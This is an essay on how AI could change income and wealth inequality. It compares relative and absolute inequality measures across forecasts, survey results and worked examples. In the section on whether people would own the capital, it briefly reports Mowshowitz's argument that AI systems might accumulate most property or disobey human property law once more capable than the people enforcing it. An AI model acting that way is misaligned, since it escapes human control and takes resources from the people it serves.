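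In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton urged hospitals to stop training radiologists. About two thirds of American radiology departments now use AI, but so far it has not displaced radiologists. Between 2016 and 2024 their number grew by 23.2 percent and their pay by 30.1 percent, compared with 9.8 percent and 36.9 percent for all workers. The ratio of their pay to the average therefore fell, but the gap in dollars widened because radiologists earn far more than the average worker.

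The lack of displacement so far is weak evidence about which scenario is right, because an economy on the extreme path would look much like one on the modest path today. All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and they diverge mostly after 2027.

Like the experiments on single tasks, statistics on pay leave out people without jobs, so they can miss AI's effect on young workers. Suppose a firm would have employed four people earning 30, 60, 60 and 90 thousand, but because of AI it does not hire the junior worker who would have earned 30. Among the three people it employs, the Gini is 0.095 instead of 0.188, and the absolute Gini is 6.7 thousand instead of 11.3 thousand. If the fourth person finds no other job and counts as earning zero, the Gini among all four is 0.321 and the absolute Gini is 16.9 thousand. Both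 measures fall among the employed and rise among all four, so for this kind of displacement, whom the data include matters more than which measure is used.

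## Forecasts of capital concentration

If machines come to do most of the work, income will depend mainly on what people own, and pay statistics will leave out most of it. Trammell and Patel predict that income will then become about as unequal as wealth, and later more unequal still, unless governments redistribute capital. Their December 2025 essay starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings.

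Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about an automated future. Their argument has four premises:

- Until now, capital has needed labour. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so when rich people save more, the return on capital falls and wages rise. This has kept the capital share roughly stable.
- Once machines can do every kind of work, extra machines stay useful however few workers there are. Capital income then outgrows wages, and the capital share approaches 100 percent.
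- When almost all income comes from capital, the distribution of income matches the distribution of income-earning capital.
- People own capital far more unequally than they earn income.

Wages don't have to fall for this to happen. Suppose a worker earns 50 thousand in wages, and an owner earns the same wage plus 50 thousand from capital. If capital income grows a hundredfold and wages stay the same, the labour share of their combined income drops from 67 to 2 percent. The ratio between the two incomes rises from 2 to 101 and the gap grows from 50 thousand to 5 million, although nobody has become poorer.

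Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that has since gone offline.) If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100 percent. The absolute Gini would rise by 79 percent even if mean income did not grow, and mean income would have to fall by 44 percent to cancel the increase. Inequality therefore rises in this forecast by both relative and absolute measures.

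People don't hold the same mix of assets, however. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house will earn much more in an automated economy. They expect the gains to go to companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini for share ownership would be 0.90. This is a minimum by the transfer principle, because holdings within each group are unequal, though Trammell and Patel don't describe it as one.

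### Why the Gini might not settle

Trammell and Patel say that income inequality would stabilise, at a Gini of perhaps 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. The 0.95 is illustrative and does not come from a model. The highest income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They expect the conditions on saving and returns to fail. Under full automation a fortune, like a country's income, grows at roughly the rate of return multiplied by the share saved. If the return is 20 percent, someone who saves 60 percent of their income gets 12 percent richer each year, and someone who saves 40 percent gets 8 percent richer. The ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 19 years. At a return of 5 percent, with the same saving rates, doubling would take 71 years. Faster growth therefore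 makes relative inequality rise faster, as well as the absolute gap. This can happen even if the high savers don't start out rich.

Large investors are likely to earn higher returns because some of the best investments are open only to them. In the United States, privately held firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Much of a young technology company's value lies in ideas that outsiders can't easily judge, so small investors will pay less for its shares than a fund that can investigate. Today the founders of such companies sometimes become richer than families with old fortunes, which limits concentration across generations. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. They concede that AI could make it easier to value companies and pool small savings, which would narrow the difference in returns.

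Even equal saving and equal opportunities would not prevent wealth from becoming concentrated, because people take different risks. Trammell and Patel report that if some people invest in roughly the way that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, their combined share of all wealth almost certainly approaches 100 percent in the very long run.

The Gini measures this process poorly because it is already close to its maximum. If 1 percent of people own everything in equal parts, the Gini is 0.99. If ownership then shrinks to 0.01 percent of people, each owner becomes a hundred times richer relative to the average, but the Gini only rises to 0.9999. The absolute Gini, which is the Gini multiplied by mean income, also rises by just 1 percent if the mean is constant. The Theil index doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, and the top income gap of the richest 0.01 percent rises about a hundredfold.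 Near the top of the scale, the choice between the Gini and another index can matter more than the choice between relative and absolute measures.

### How high the capital share could go

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but objects that a rising share need not reach 100 percent. The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital raises the capital share when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1. Most estimates for the past suggest that it is below 1.

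Even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, the capital share can reach 100 percent in only two ways. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task at which humans have a comparative advantage. Or capital could grow without limit, so that capital income far exceeds the wages people still earn. Unlimited growth requires the return on an extra machine to stay above what savers demand, however many machines there already are. If land or energy runs short, the return may fall below that level, and accumulation would then stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

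Albrecht adds that fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. Savers might want 3 percent a year for waiting, but an AI chip can lose 30 percent of its value in a year, so it would have to earn 33 percent. Obsolescence can delay capital accumulation, but scarce land or energy is more likely to end it. If a $100 chip earns only $30 a year, investors stop buying. But chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, so next year's $100 chip may earn $40 and be worth buying. If progress stops, chips no longer become obsolete, and with physical wear of 5 percent a year the required return drops to about 8 percent.

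A capital share that stops at 70 percent would still produce very high inequality. Suppose capital income is 30 percent of the total today, has the same Gini as wealth (0.75), and goes to the same people as high wages. An overall Gini of 0.42 then implies a wage Gini of about 0.28. If the Ginis for capital income and wages stay the same while the capital share rises to 70 percent, the overall Gini becomes 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.28, or 0.61, just under the South African record. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) make the more modest claim that a much higher capital share would tend to raise inequality a lot even if many well-paid jobs remained. Albrecht's objection weakens the case for a Gini of 0.95 much more than the case for rising inequality. Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would lower wages, which is a separate policy question.

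### Whether people would own the capital

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that the conclusion follows from the premises but lists several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humanity has to survive, people have to keep owning most of the capital and making sensible decisions about it, and governments have to respect property claims of any size. Mowshowitz finds this combination implausible. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, the best investors will be AI systems, and they will end up with most of it. If they are not allowed to, they still might disobey human property law once they are far more capable than the people who enforce it. Mowshowitz also thinks voters who kept real power would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes.

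No index of inequality among people would detect a transfer of ownership to machines. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of its income fell from 100 to 1 percent, their total income would stay the same. If they also divided it as before, neither the Gini nor the absolute Gini would change. The forecast of a Gini near 1 is therefore about a future in which AI does all the work and people own all the AI. Mowshowitz doubts that this future is likely, which does not affect the arithmetic within it.

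### When every fortune grows at the same rate

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a simpler forecast from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. In this forecast, AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has access to equally good AI investment advice. All savings then earn the same return, and every fortune grows at the same rate. The economy may grow very quickly while the distribution of wealth hardly changes.

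If everyone's wealth grows by the same factor, relative measures of inequality stay fixed and absolute ones grow with the economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander gives the example that if the economy grows a hundredfold, anyone with $25,000 in the stock market ends up with $2.5 million. Someone with $1 million would end up with $100 million, so the ratio between them would still be 40, but the gap would grow from $975,000 to $97.5 million.

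People who start with nothing, about a quarter of Americans by Trammell and Patel's count, still have nothing. Alexander answers that redistributing 1 percent of wealth after hundredfold growth would be enough to keep them as well off as today. The table applies this claim to three people, one starting with nothing, one with $25,000 and one with $1 million.

| Wealth (thousands of dollars) | Today | After hundredfold growth | After growth, with 1% shared equally |
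|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 0 | 0 | 342 |
| Middle | 25 | 2,500 | 2,817 |
| Richest | 1,000 | 100,000 | 99,342 |
| Gini | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.644 |
| Absolute Gini | 222 | 22,222 | 22,000 |

The 1 percent raises the poorest person's wealth from nothing to $342,000, the average wealth of the three today. But the Gini falls by only 1 percent of its value, and the absolute Gini is still 99 times its original level.

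Equal returns alone would not keep the distribution of wealth unchanged, because people also have living expenses. Suppose everyone earns 20 percent on their wealth, has no other income and spends $20,000 a year. A person with $100,000 spends the whole return and stays at $100,000. A person with $1 million saves $180,000 in the first year and has about $5.7 million after ten, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to 57. A person with $90,000 spends more than the return from the start and runs out of money after about 13 years. For the distribution to stay unchanged, people would also have to save equal shares of their income, which is Trammell and Patel's condition on saving. This condition is hardest to meet when some people have little wealth.

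Alexander gives other reasons for doubt. Shares in AI companies may rise by orders of magnitude before growth evens out, so the distribution could settle at a much more unequal point than today's. Differences in saving could also create new inequality. If everyone received a basic income of $50,000 and returns briefly reached a thousandfold a year, a person who invested half of one year's payment would have $25 million a year later. People alive early would become far richer than anyone born later.

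Alexander also notes that large families have historically broken up large fortunes, though he doubts this would matter much. If every family has four children and splits its wealth among them, the money gaps shrink to a quarter but every ratio stays the same, so relative inequality does not change. It falls only if richer families have more children than poorer ones. In the past, heirs to a divided fortune also drifted toward the middle because most income came from work, which would no longer be true under full automation.

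Whether a frozen distribution of wealth is acceptable depends partly on what extra wealth can buy. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a scenario in which people's wealth when advanced AI arrives becomes permanent ownership of galaxies. The post accepts that more luxuries soon add little to well-being, but argues that resources would also buy computing power and years of life, roughly in proportion. The owner of a thousand galaxies would then live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. If so, well-being rises roughly in proportion to wealth, and an absolute measure suits this case.

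### What economists expect by 2050

Economists surveyed on AI expect wealth to become more concentrated, but they expect a much smaller increase than Trammell and Patel do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with proven records of accuracy) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Trammell is one of the paper's fifteen authors.

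Respondents forecast what they expected to happen, and what they would expect under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050. The 2025 output figure is calculated from their growth rates.

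| | Latest figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (trillions) | $23.6 (2025) | $43.7 | $54.7 |
| Top 10 percent's share of wealth | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Labour share | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% |

The top 10 percent's share of wealth has ranged from 62.7 to 73.2 percent since the 1980s. It last reached 80 percent in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The same group already owns 93 percent of publicly traded shares, so if Trammell and Patel are right that wealth will come to consist mostly of companies, even the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress is too low. Economists who explained their forecasts often cited the shift from labour to capital, as well as tax policy and historical trends.

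Median household income rises in every scenario, and rises more when AI progress is faster, but it grows far less than output. In the overall forecast, output grows by 85 percent and median household income by 16 percent. Under rapid progress, they grow by 132 and 24 percent. More households will share the output by 2050, but if their number grew by a fifth, output per household would still rise by 54 percent in the overall forecast. The difference suggests that most of the growth goes to households above the median or never reaches households as income. It may also mean that respondents extended each historical series separately. Karger and colleagues think the past data shown beside each question may have influenced the answers too much.

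### The same forecasts in dollars

The economists' forecasts of output and of the top 10 percent's share of wealth together give a rough idea of the amounts. This calculation assumes that total wealth stays proportional to output and, for simplicity, equals one year of it. Wealth is actually several times annual output, but using the true ratio would multiply every amount by the same number.

| | Today | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid AI progress |
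|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of the top 10 percent (trillions) | $16.8 | $32.8 | $43.8 |
| Wealth of the other 90 percent (trillions) | $6.8 | $10.9 | $10.9 |
| Ratio of average wealth | 22 | 27 | 36 |
| Gap in average wealth (today = 100) | 100 | 197 | 265 |

Relative and absolute inequality both rise in both forecasts, and both are higher under rapid progress. Neither measure shows that, although rapid progress makes the economy 25 percent larger, the bottom 90 percent hold the same wealth as they would have otherwise and the top 10 percent hold a third more. The rule for total pay and the labour share applies here too. When the bottom 90 percent's share falls from 25 to 20 percent, output has to be 25/20, or 1.25, times as large to keep their wealth the same, and this is almost exactly the increase the economists expect.

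This near-perfect balance is sensitive to small changes in the top share. If the top share under rapid progress were 79 percent instead of 80, the bottom 90 percent would hold 5 percent more than in the overall forecast. The economists' uncertainty was much wider than one percentage point. Their median 10th- and 90th-percentile forecasts for the top share under rapid progress were 69.9 percent and 85.2 percent. With a top share of 69.9 percent, the bottom 90 percent would hold about 50 percent more than in the overall forecast, and with 85.2 percent, about 25 percent less.

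Superforecasters expected rapid progress to raise the top 10 percent's share of wealth only from 74.5 to 75 percent. They also expected faster growth under rapid progress than the economists did. By the same calculation, the economy would be nearly 40 percent larger and the bottom 90 percent would hold about 36 percent more wealth. AI professionals and the public gave the same forecasts as the economists, 75 and 80 percent.

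Multiplying one median forecast by another can also mislead, because the two may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters expect output of 40, 50 and 60, and expect the bottom 90 percent to hold 10, 30 and 20 percent of it. Multiplying the median output of 50 by the median share of 20 percent gives 10. But the three forecasters expect the bottom 90 percent to hold 4, 15 and 12, and the median of those amounts is 12. The assumption that wealth stays proportional to output is also doubtful. If investors paid more for each dollar of output and each group's share of wealth stayed the same, everyone's wealth would rise in dollars but the ratios between groups would not change.

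The results also depend on the starting estimate of the top 10 percent's share of wealth. Karger and colleagues put it at 71.2 percent, while Barr's figure for the top tenth of households is 59 percent. Such estimates can differ because some count people and others households, because they include different assets, such as pension rights, and because private companies are hard to value until they are sold. With a 59 percent share, the average wealth of the top 10 percent would be 13 times that of the bottom 90 percent today, instead of 22 times. Adding the increases the economists forecast, 3.8 percentage points overall and 8.8 under rapid progress, would give ratios of 15 and 19 in 2050. Inequality would still rise by both measures, but the bottom 90 percent would hold about 8 percent more wealth under rapid progress than in the overall forecast, whereas with a starting share of 71.2 percent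 they would hold the same amount in both.

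## Living standards, relative position and power

When economists forecast that the median household will gain a little by 2050 and the richest tenth will gain a lot, people disagree about whether that is good news, partly because they are answering different questions. These include how well poor households live, how many dollars separate them from the rich, what fraction of the total each group holds, and who has power over others. Absolute measures of inequality address the dollar gap, and relative measures address the fractions. Neither measures living standards or power.

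| Question | Example of a figure (thousands) | Starting point | Doubling | Owners' boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well do the poor live? | Poorest household's income | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| How large is the money gap? | Richest income minus poorest | 130 | 260 | 420 |
| What fraction does each group hold? | Richest household's share | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Who can command others? | Richest household's income against the other four combined | 150 to 150 | 300 to 300 | 450 to 225 |

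In the owners' boom, the poorest household can buy 50% more, but the other three figures worsen. The last row is a crude proxy for power. At the starting point, the four poorer households could together match the richest one's spending in an auction or an election campaign, but after the boom they have half as much money as it does.

### The case that living standards are enough

Some leaders of AI companies treat living standards as the question that matters. According to Political Wire's *Sam Altman Says He’s ‘Politically Homeless’* (2025), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to hear how politicians would "make everyone have the stuff billionaires have", not how they would eliminate billionaires. Elon Musk wants the government to send everyone a "universal high income" and promises that with AI and robots "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk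 Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). On this view, if AI meets everybody's needs and most of their wishes, it does little harm that someone else owns far more.

Altman also said that nobody can raise the floor for very long without raising the ceiling. Even if that is true, inequality can fall substantially. In both the equal-grants and the catching-up futures, the richest household gains and the Gini falls. Someone who accepts Altman's claim can still prefer either future to the owners' boom.

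In *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, Robert Atkinson argues that AI won't raise inequality much, not that inequality is unimportant. He says that AI companies must compete for customers, which limits their profits, and that robots won't replace plumbers or nurses. He adds that if AI eliminated half of all high-wage jobs, such as those of lawyers and consultants, other people would pay less for these services and fewer people would earn high incomes.

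Atkinson also thinks that inequality comes mainly from the very highest earners, such as a basketball star on $50 million or a hedge fund manager on $500 million, rather than from a doctor on $500,000. If so, having fewer well-paid lawyers would barely reduce inequality. The point about prices is sounder, since cheaper services raise the living standard of anyone who buys them.

### Comparison and well-being

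The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that happiness depends more on how people compare with others than on how much they have. Growing up in small-town Wisconsin, Thompson felt some status from taking a flight at about ten, because many friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. Thompson thinks that people who are human enough to be jealous will also want things that other humans make, so some paid work will remain, and doesn't conclude that governments should tax capital.

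People may judge their incomes by how many dollars they are behind others, or only by how many people are ahead of them. Suppose you earn $20,000 and two other people earn $30,000 and $40,000. If their incomes rise to $40,000 and $50,000, your shortfall grows but your rank stays the same. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, tested these possibilities on survey data from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 79 of the 88 countries where they could compare models using 2023–24 data, the version that counted only rank and ignored the size of income gaps fit best.

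Moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income ranking was associated with a life rating almost one point higher on a ten-point scale. Income itself had no clear association with the rating after controlling for rank.

Taken literally, this makes the doubling, the equal grants and the owners' boom equally good for well-being, because nobody changes rank in any of them. It supports neither ratios nor differences as the measure of inequality. AI would affect well-being only by changing people's rank. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, an office worker on 100 and an electrician on 80 would end up on about 88 and 107, so the office worker would lose rank and the electrician would gain it.

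There are good reasons not to take the finding about income rank too literally. The survey evidence is observational, and the result for rank disappeared when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size. Income did matter when they stopped controlling for national characteristics such as health spending, which growth helps to fund. Their main comparison of rank with income also excluded the lowest and highest 5 percent of incomes, so it can't show how people react to trillionaires.

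LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 168 studies, covering more than 11 million people, by the psychologist Nicolas Sommet and colleagues. They found that living in a more unequal place had an average effect of about zero on well-being and mental health. This surprising result would make sense if well-being depends on rank, because an unequal country has just as many people in the bottom tenth as an equal one. But more inequality went with worse mental health in low-income populations, and with more distress when inflation was high. Sommet concludes that governments should concentrate on lifting people out of poverty.

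Relative income may not become more important to people as AI makes them richer. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) reports that relative income has a smaller effect on life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones, and absolute income has a larger effect, whereas the economist Fred Hirsch expected relative income to matter more in rich societies. I would put limited weight on the paper's finding when judging an economy many times richer than any in the data.

 

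Thompson's Instagram example raises the further difficulty of whom people compare themselves with. Among five households ranked by income, the middle one has two below it and two above. If its members start following two much richer strangers online, they have two below them and four above, although nobody's income has changed. McGill University's *Feeling poorer than peers linked to lower wellbeing* (2026) reports that people who feel worse off than their peers are more likely to feel stuck or disconnected, even at similar incomes. Unhappy people may also be quicker to feel poor, so the link could run in either direction.

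### Goods in fixed supply

Relative income also matters to people who never envy anyone, because AI can't increase the supply of everything. Robots might give every household a large flat with expensive fittings, but a building has only one top floor and a city has limited land near its centre. One household can have more of that land only if another has less.

Suppose every household spends the same fraction of its income on well-placed land. Each household's share of the land then equals its share of total income. In the doubling, the price of land doubles and everyone keeps the land they had. In the owners' boom, total income rises from 300 to 675 thousand, so the price of land rises by 125 percent. The poorest household's income rises by only 50 percent, so it gets a third less land but 50 percent more of everything else.

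Whether that household is better off depends on how much of its budget goes to land. By a standard cost-of-living formula, the gain and the loss cancel out if it spends half its income on land (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). Its real income falls by about 8 percent if it spends 60 percent on land and rises by about 18 percent if it spends 30 percent, though its measured income rises by half in both cases. A relative measure is therefore the better guide for goods in fixed supply, because proportional growth leaves everyone's portion the same however wide the money gap becomes.

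San Francisco is an early, small-scale example of how AI wealth can price out other buyers. NPR's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) reports that the median home price there rose 25 percent in a year, and that one agent's clients had competed with dozens of other bidders for a single property. After a price rise of that size, a buyer whose pay had risen by 10 percent could afford 12 percent less housing. Maxwell (2026), in *The ‘AI Elite’ Are Making Even Six-Figure-Earning SF Tech Workers Feel Priced*, describes a couple with a joint income in the mid-six figures who spent three months looking for a home. They are rich by national standards, but not compared with the people bidding against them. AI money is only part of the cause, because workers are also returning to offices and the city has long had too few homes.

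Cheap AI goods do not necessarily make land more expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply, such as land, and a basic resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. Total rent on the fixed good is proportional to the amount of the resource people consume directly, so rent rises only if total spending on the automated good falls.

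Suppose there are 100 units of the resource, 40 go into automated goods, and rent equals the remaining 60. If AI cuts the price of automated goods to a tenth and people buy twice as many, spending on them falls to 8 and rent rises to 92. If people instead buy fifteen times as many, spending rises to 60 and rent falls to 40.

In this model, each person's access to the fixed good depends on their share of purchasing power and their share of the good's ownership. If the two count equally, a worker with 75 percent of the purchasing power and 25 percent of the land gets half the use of the land, and a retired landowner with the opposite shares gets the other half. Dividing ownership of the land equally between them would raise the worker's portion to 62.5 percent. Equalising one asset can therefore make access less equal if the people who own little of it are rich in other ways. The model has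 only one fixed good and assumes perfect competition, and Song's numbers are simulations, not estimates for a real economy.

### Cheaper goods and different baskets

Rich and poor households buy different things, so AI can change the real gap between them by changing prices, even if money incomes stay the same. According to *The Inflation of Resetting Workers* (2026), the poorest fifth of euro area households spend 33 to 40 percent of their budgets on food and energy, while the richest fifth spend 17 to 22 percent.

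The table shows the real incomes of the poorest and richest of the five households, whose nominal incomes are 20 and 150 thousand, if AI halves some prices and leaves the rest unchanged. The figures use the same cost-of-living formula, assuming the poorer household spends 36 percent of its budget on food and energy and the richer one 20 percent.

| What halves in price | Poorest (thousands) | Richest (thousands) | Ratio | Gap (thousands) |
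|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 150 | 7.5 | 130 |
| Food and energy | 25.7 | 172.3 | 6.7 | 147 |
| Everything else | 31.2 | 261.2 | 8.4 | 230 |

Cheaper food and energy help the poor more in percentage terms, so the ratio narrows, but the gap still widens, as in the catching-up future. If AI makes everything else cheaper instead, both the ratio and the gap grow. The poorest household still prefers this to cheaper food and energy, because it spends most of its budget on other things. A Gini coefficient calculated from money incomes would be the same in all three rows, as would one that adjusted every household's income by the same price index.

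These formulas leave out the gains of people who start buying something because it has become cheap. A household that could never afford a lawyer spends nothing on lawyers, so a fall in legal fees does not change its calculated cost of living. It may still gain a lot from legal advice that costs almost nothing, which supports Atkinson's argument.

### Wealth as power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" that bring outsize political influence, as Fortune (2026) reports. The economist Paul Krugman is more worried about the concentration of wealth and power that predates AI. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that the America of the 1950s and 1960s, with its progressive taxes and strict antitrust policy, would probably have contained much of the damage from AI. Today, he argues,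 wealth buys policies that create more wealth, such as low taxes on capital.

Amodei writes about trillions, an absolute amount of money, while Krugman writes about concentration, which is measured in shares. The difference matters because influence could depend on wealth in several ways. The table uses income instead of wealth and includes the equal-grants future, in which every household gains 60 thousand.

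| If influence follows | Starting point | Doubling | Equal grants | Owners' boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the richest household's share of the total | 50% | 50% | 35% | 67% |
| its lead over the next richest (thousands) | 90 | 180 | 90 | 360 |
| having at least 200 thousand | 0 households | 1 household | 1 household | 1 household |

Equal grants reduce the richest household's influence under the first rule, leave it the same under the second and raise it under the third. The three rules give the same result only for the owners' boom.

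Whether power follows shares of wealth or gaps in dollars depends largely on what happens to the price of influence. A legislature has a fixed number of seats and voters have limited attention, so rich rivals may bid up the cost of reaching them, as they do with land. Influence would then depend on shares of wealth, and growth that raised every fortune by the same percentage would not make anyone more powerful. If AI makes lobbying and persuasion cheap to produce in any quantity, their price need not rise with fortunes, and a lead in dollars would matter more.

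Counting the people above a wealth threshold suits power that can be bought at a roughly fixed price, such as by owning a local newspaper or funding a campaign against one legislator. If the threshold were $1 billion and everyone's wealth grew a hundredfold, everyone who has $10 million today would reach it. Neither the Gini nor the absolute Gini shows how many people are above the threshold. A larger number might even disperse power, because these people would often want different things.

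Research on money and politics has not settled whether influence follows shares, gaps or thresholds. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion surveys. The US government adopted about 45 percent of the changes that four fifths of affluent people favoured and 18 percent of those that only one fifth favoured, while the views of average citizens made almost no independent difference. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agree on about 90 percent of such proposals, and that the rich get their way in only 53 percent of the disagreements. Both studies define "rich" by rank, at roughly the 90th percentile of income, which is far below any billionaire, so their results can't distinguish between the three possibilities.

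Power over a person also depends on what that person can refuse. Musk has called money "a database for labor allocation", according to Fortune (2025), but a rich household's money directs other people's work only if those people need the pay. In the owners' boom, the poorest household's extra 10 thousand makes it easier to turn down a bad job. A universal high income could do the same, but people who lived entirely on government payments would depend on whoever controlled them. Two households with the same living standard can therefore differ greatly in how free they are.

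### The figures in Barr's speech

In the title of the July 2026 speech, Barr presents broadly rising living standards and rising inequality as alternatives, though the owners' boom can bring both. Most of the speech describes scenarios without numbers. The main figures answer these questions:

| Barr's figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The top fifth of US households earn 52% of income and the bottom fifth 3% | What fraction each group holds |
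| The top tenth hold 59% of wealth, the top thousandth 15% and the bottom half less than 3% | What fraction each group holds |
| The United States is the sixth most unequal country in the G20 | What fraction each group holds, summarised by the Gini |
| 43% of workers with a graduate degree used AI in the past month, against 10% of those with a high school degree or less | None of the four; it concerns access to AI |
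| AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and improved quality by 18% | None of the four; it concerns productivity |

Every figure on inequality in Barr's speech is relative. Barr gives no number for how well poor households live or for the money gap. Barr also discusses the danger that a few AI firms will dominate the market, but that is power over customers and competitors, and he does not quantify it either. He says the difference in AI use could favour either users or non-users, because workers who don't use AI fall behind if it assists people but are safer if it replaces them.

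Income shares and mean income together determine the money gap between the top and bottom fifths. The top fifth's average income is 2.6 times the mean and the bottom fifth's is 0.15 times, so the gap is 2.45 times mean household income. If mean income doubled while the bottom fifth's share fell from 3 to 2 percent, the poorest fifth would be a third richer, not counting any change in the price of land.

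## Taxes and transfers under each measure

A flat tax takes the same percentage of everyone's income, so it shrinks the money gaps between people without changing the ratios between their incomes. An equal payment reduces the ratios without changing the gaps. A government that collects a flat tax and returns it in equal payments therefore reduces both absolute and relative inequality, the first through the tax and the second through the payments.

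| Policy | Incomes (thousands) | Mean | Gini | Absolute Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 30, 40, 60, 150 | 60 | 0.387 | 23.2 |
| 20% tax, returned in equal payments | 28, 36, 44, 60, 132 | 60 | 0.309 | 18.6 |
| Payment of 12 to each, funded from outside | 32, 42, 52, 72, 162 | 72 | 0.322 | 23.2 |
| 20% tax, revenue leaves the group | 16, 24, 32, 48, 120 | 48 | 0.387 | 18.6 |

If the tax rate is t and the payment is b, a household with income x ends up with (1 − t)x + b. Whatever b is, the differences between households and the absolute Gini all shrink by the fraction t. The ordinary Gini is the new absolute Gini divided by the new mean, (1 − t) × 60 + b. When the payments equal the tax revenue, the mean stays at 60 and both Ginis fall by the fraction t.

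Wasting tax revenue does not change the absolute Gini. If half the revenue from the 20 percent tax were lost in administration, each household would get 6 instead of 12, and the ordinary Gini would fall only to 0.344. The absolute Gini would fall to 18.6 whether the government returned all of the revenue, half of it or none. The last row of the table is a case of levelling down. In the IMF economists' simulation, a capital tax shrank the economy, and the absolute Gini fell because of lower wages.

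Whether money comes from outside the measured group depends on whom the statistics cover. Suppose a sixth household, the owner of an AI company, has an income of 1,060 and pays a tax of 60, which the other five share equally. Among all six, the Gini falls from 0.684 to 0.640 and the absolute Gini from 155 to 145. A survey that missed the owner would give the result in the third row of the table, with no change in the absolute Gini.

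### Workers AI replaces and workers who build it

These calculations treat incomes before tax as given. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how AI changes pay and what taxes could then do about it. Their model has three groups of workers. AI can do the work of the first group, such as customer service staff and routine coders. The second group, such as machine learning engineers, builds AI but can also work elsewhere. The third group, such as nurses and teachers, uses AI without building it or competing with it.

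Suppose one engineer can build enough AI to do the work of four replaceable workers. As long as employers use both AI and replaceable workers, the AI must cost the same as the workers it can replace. The engineer's output then sells for four times a replaceable worker's wage, and any other employer who wants an engineer has to match that. As AI improves, that multiple rises, and the replaceable worker's wage falls with the price of AI. Because this result depends on prices, it holds even if very few people work in AI companies.

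In one of the paper's examples, three groups of equal size each earn a wage of 100 before AI. When AI is four times as productive as when firms first found it worth using, the paper's formulas give wages of 46 for replaceable workers, 186 for AI builders and 116 for everyone else. Output has risen by 16 percent, so the third group's wage has exactly kept pace with it. Replaceable workers have lost in absolute and relative terms, and the gap between them and the other groups has widened both as a ratio and in money. If replaceable workers had started out better paid than the third group, inequality between those two groups would have fallen before it rose.

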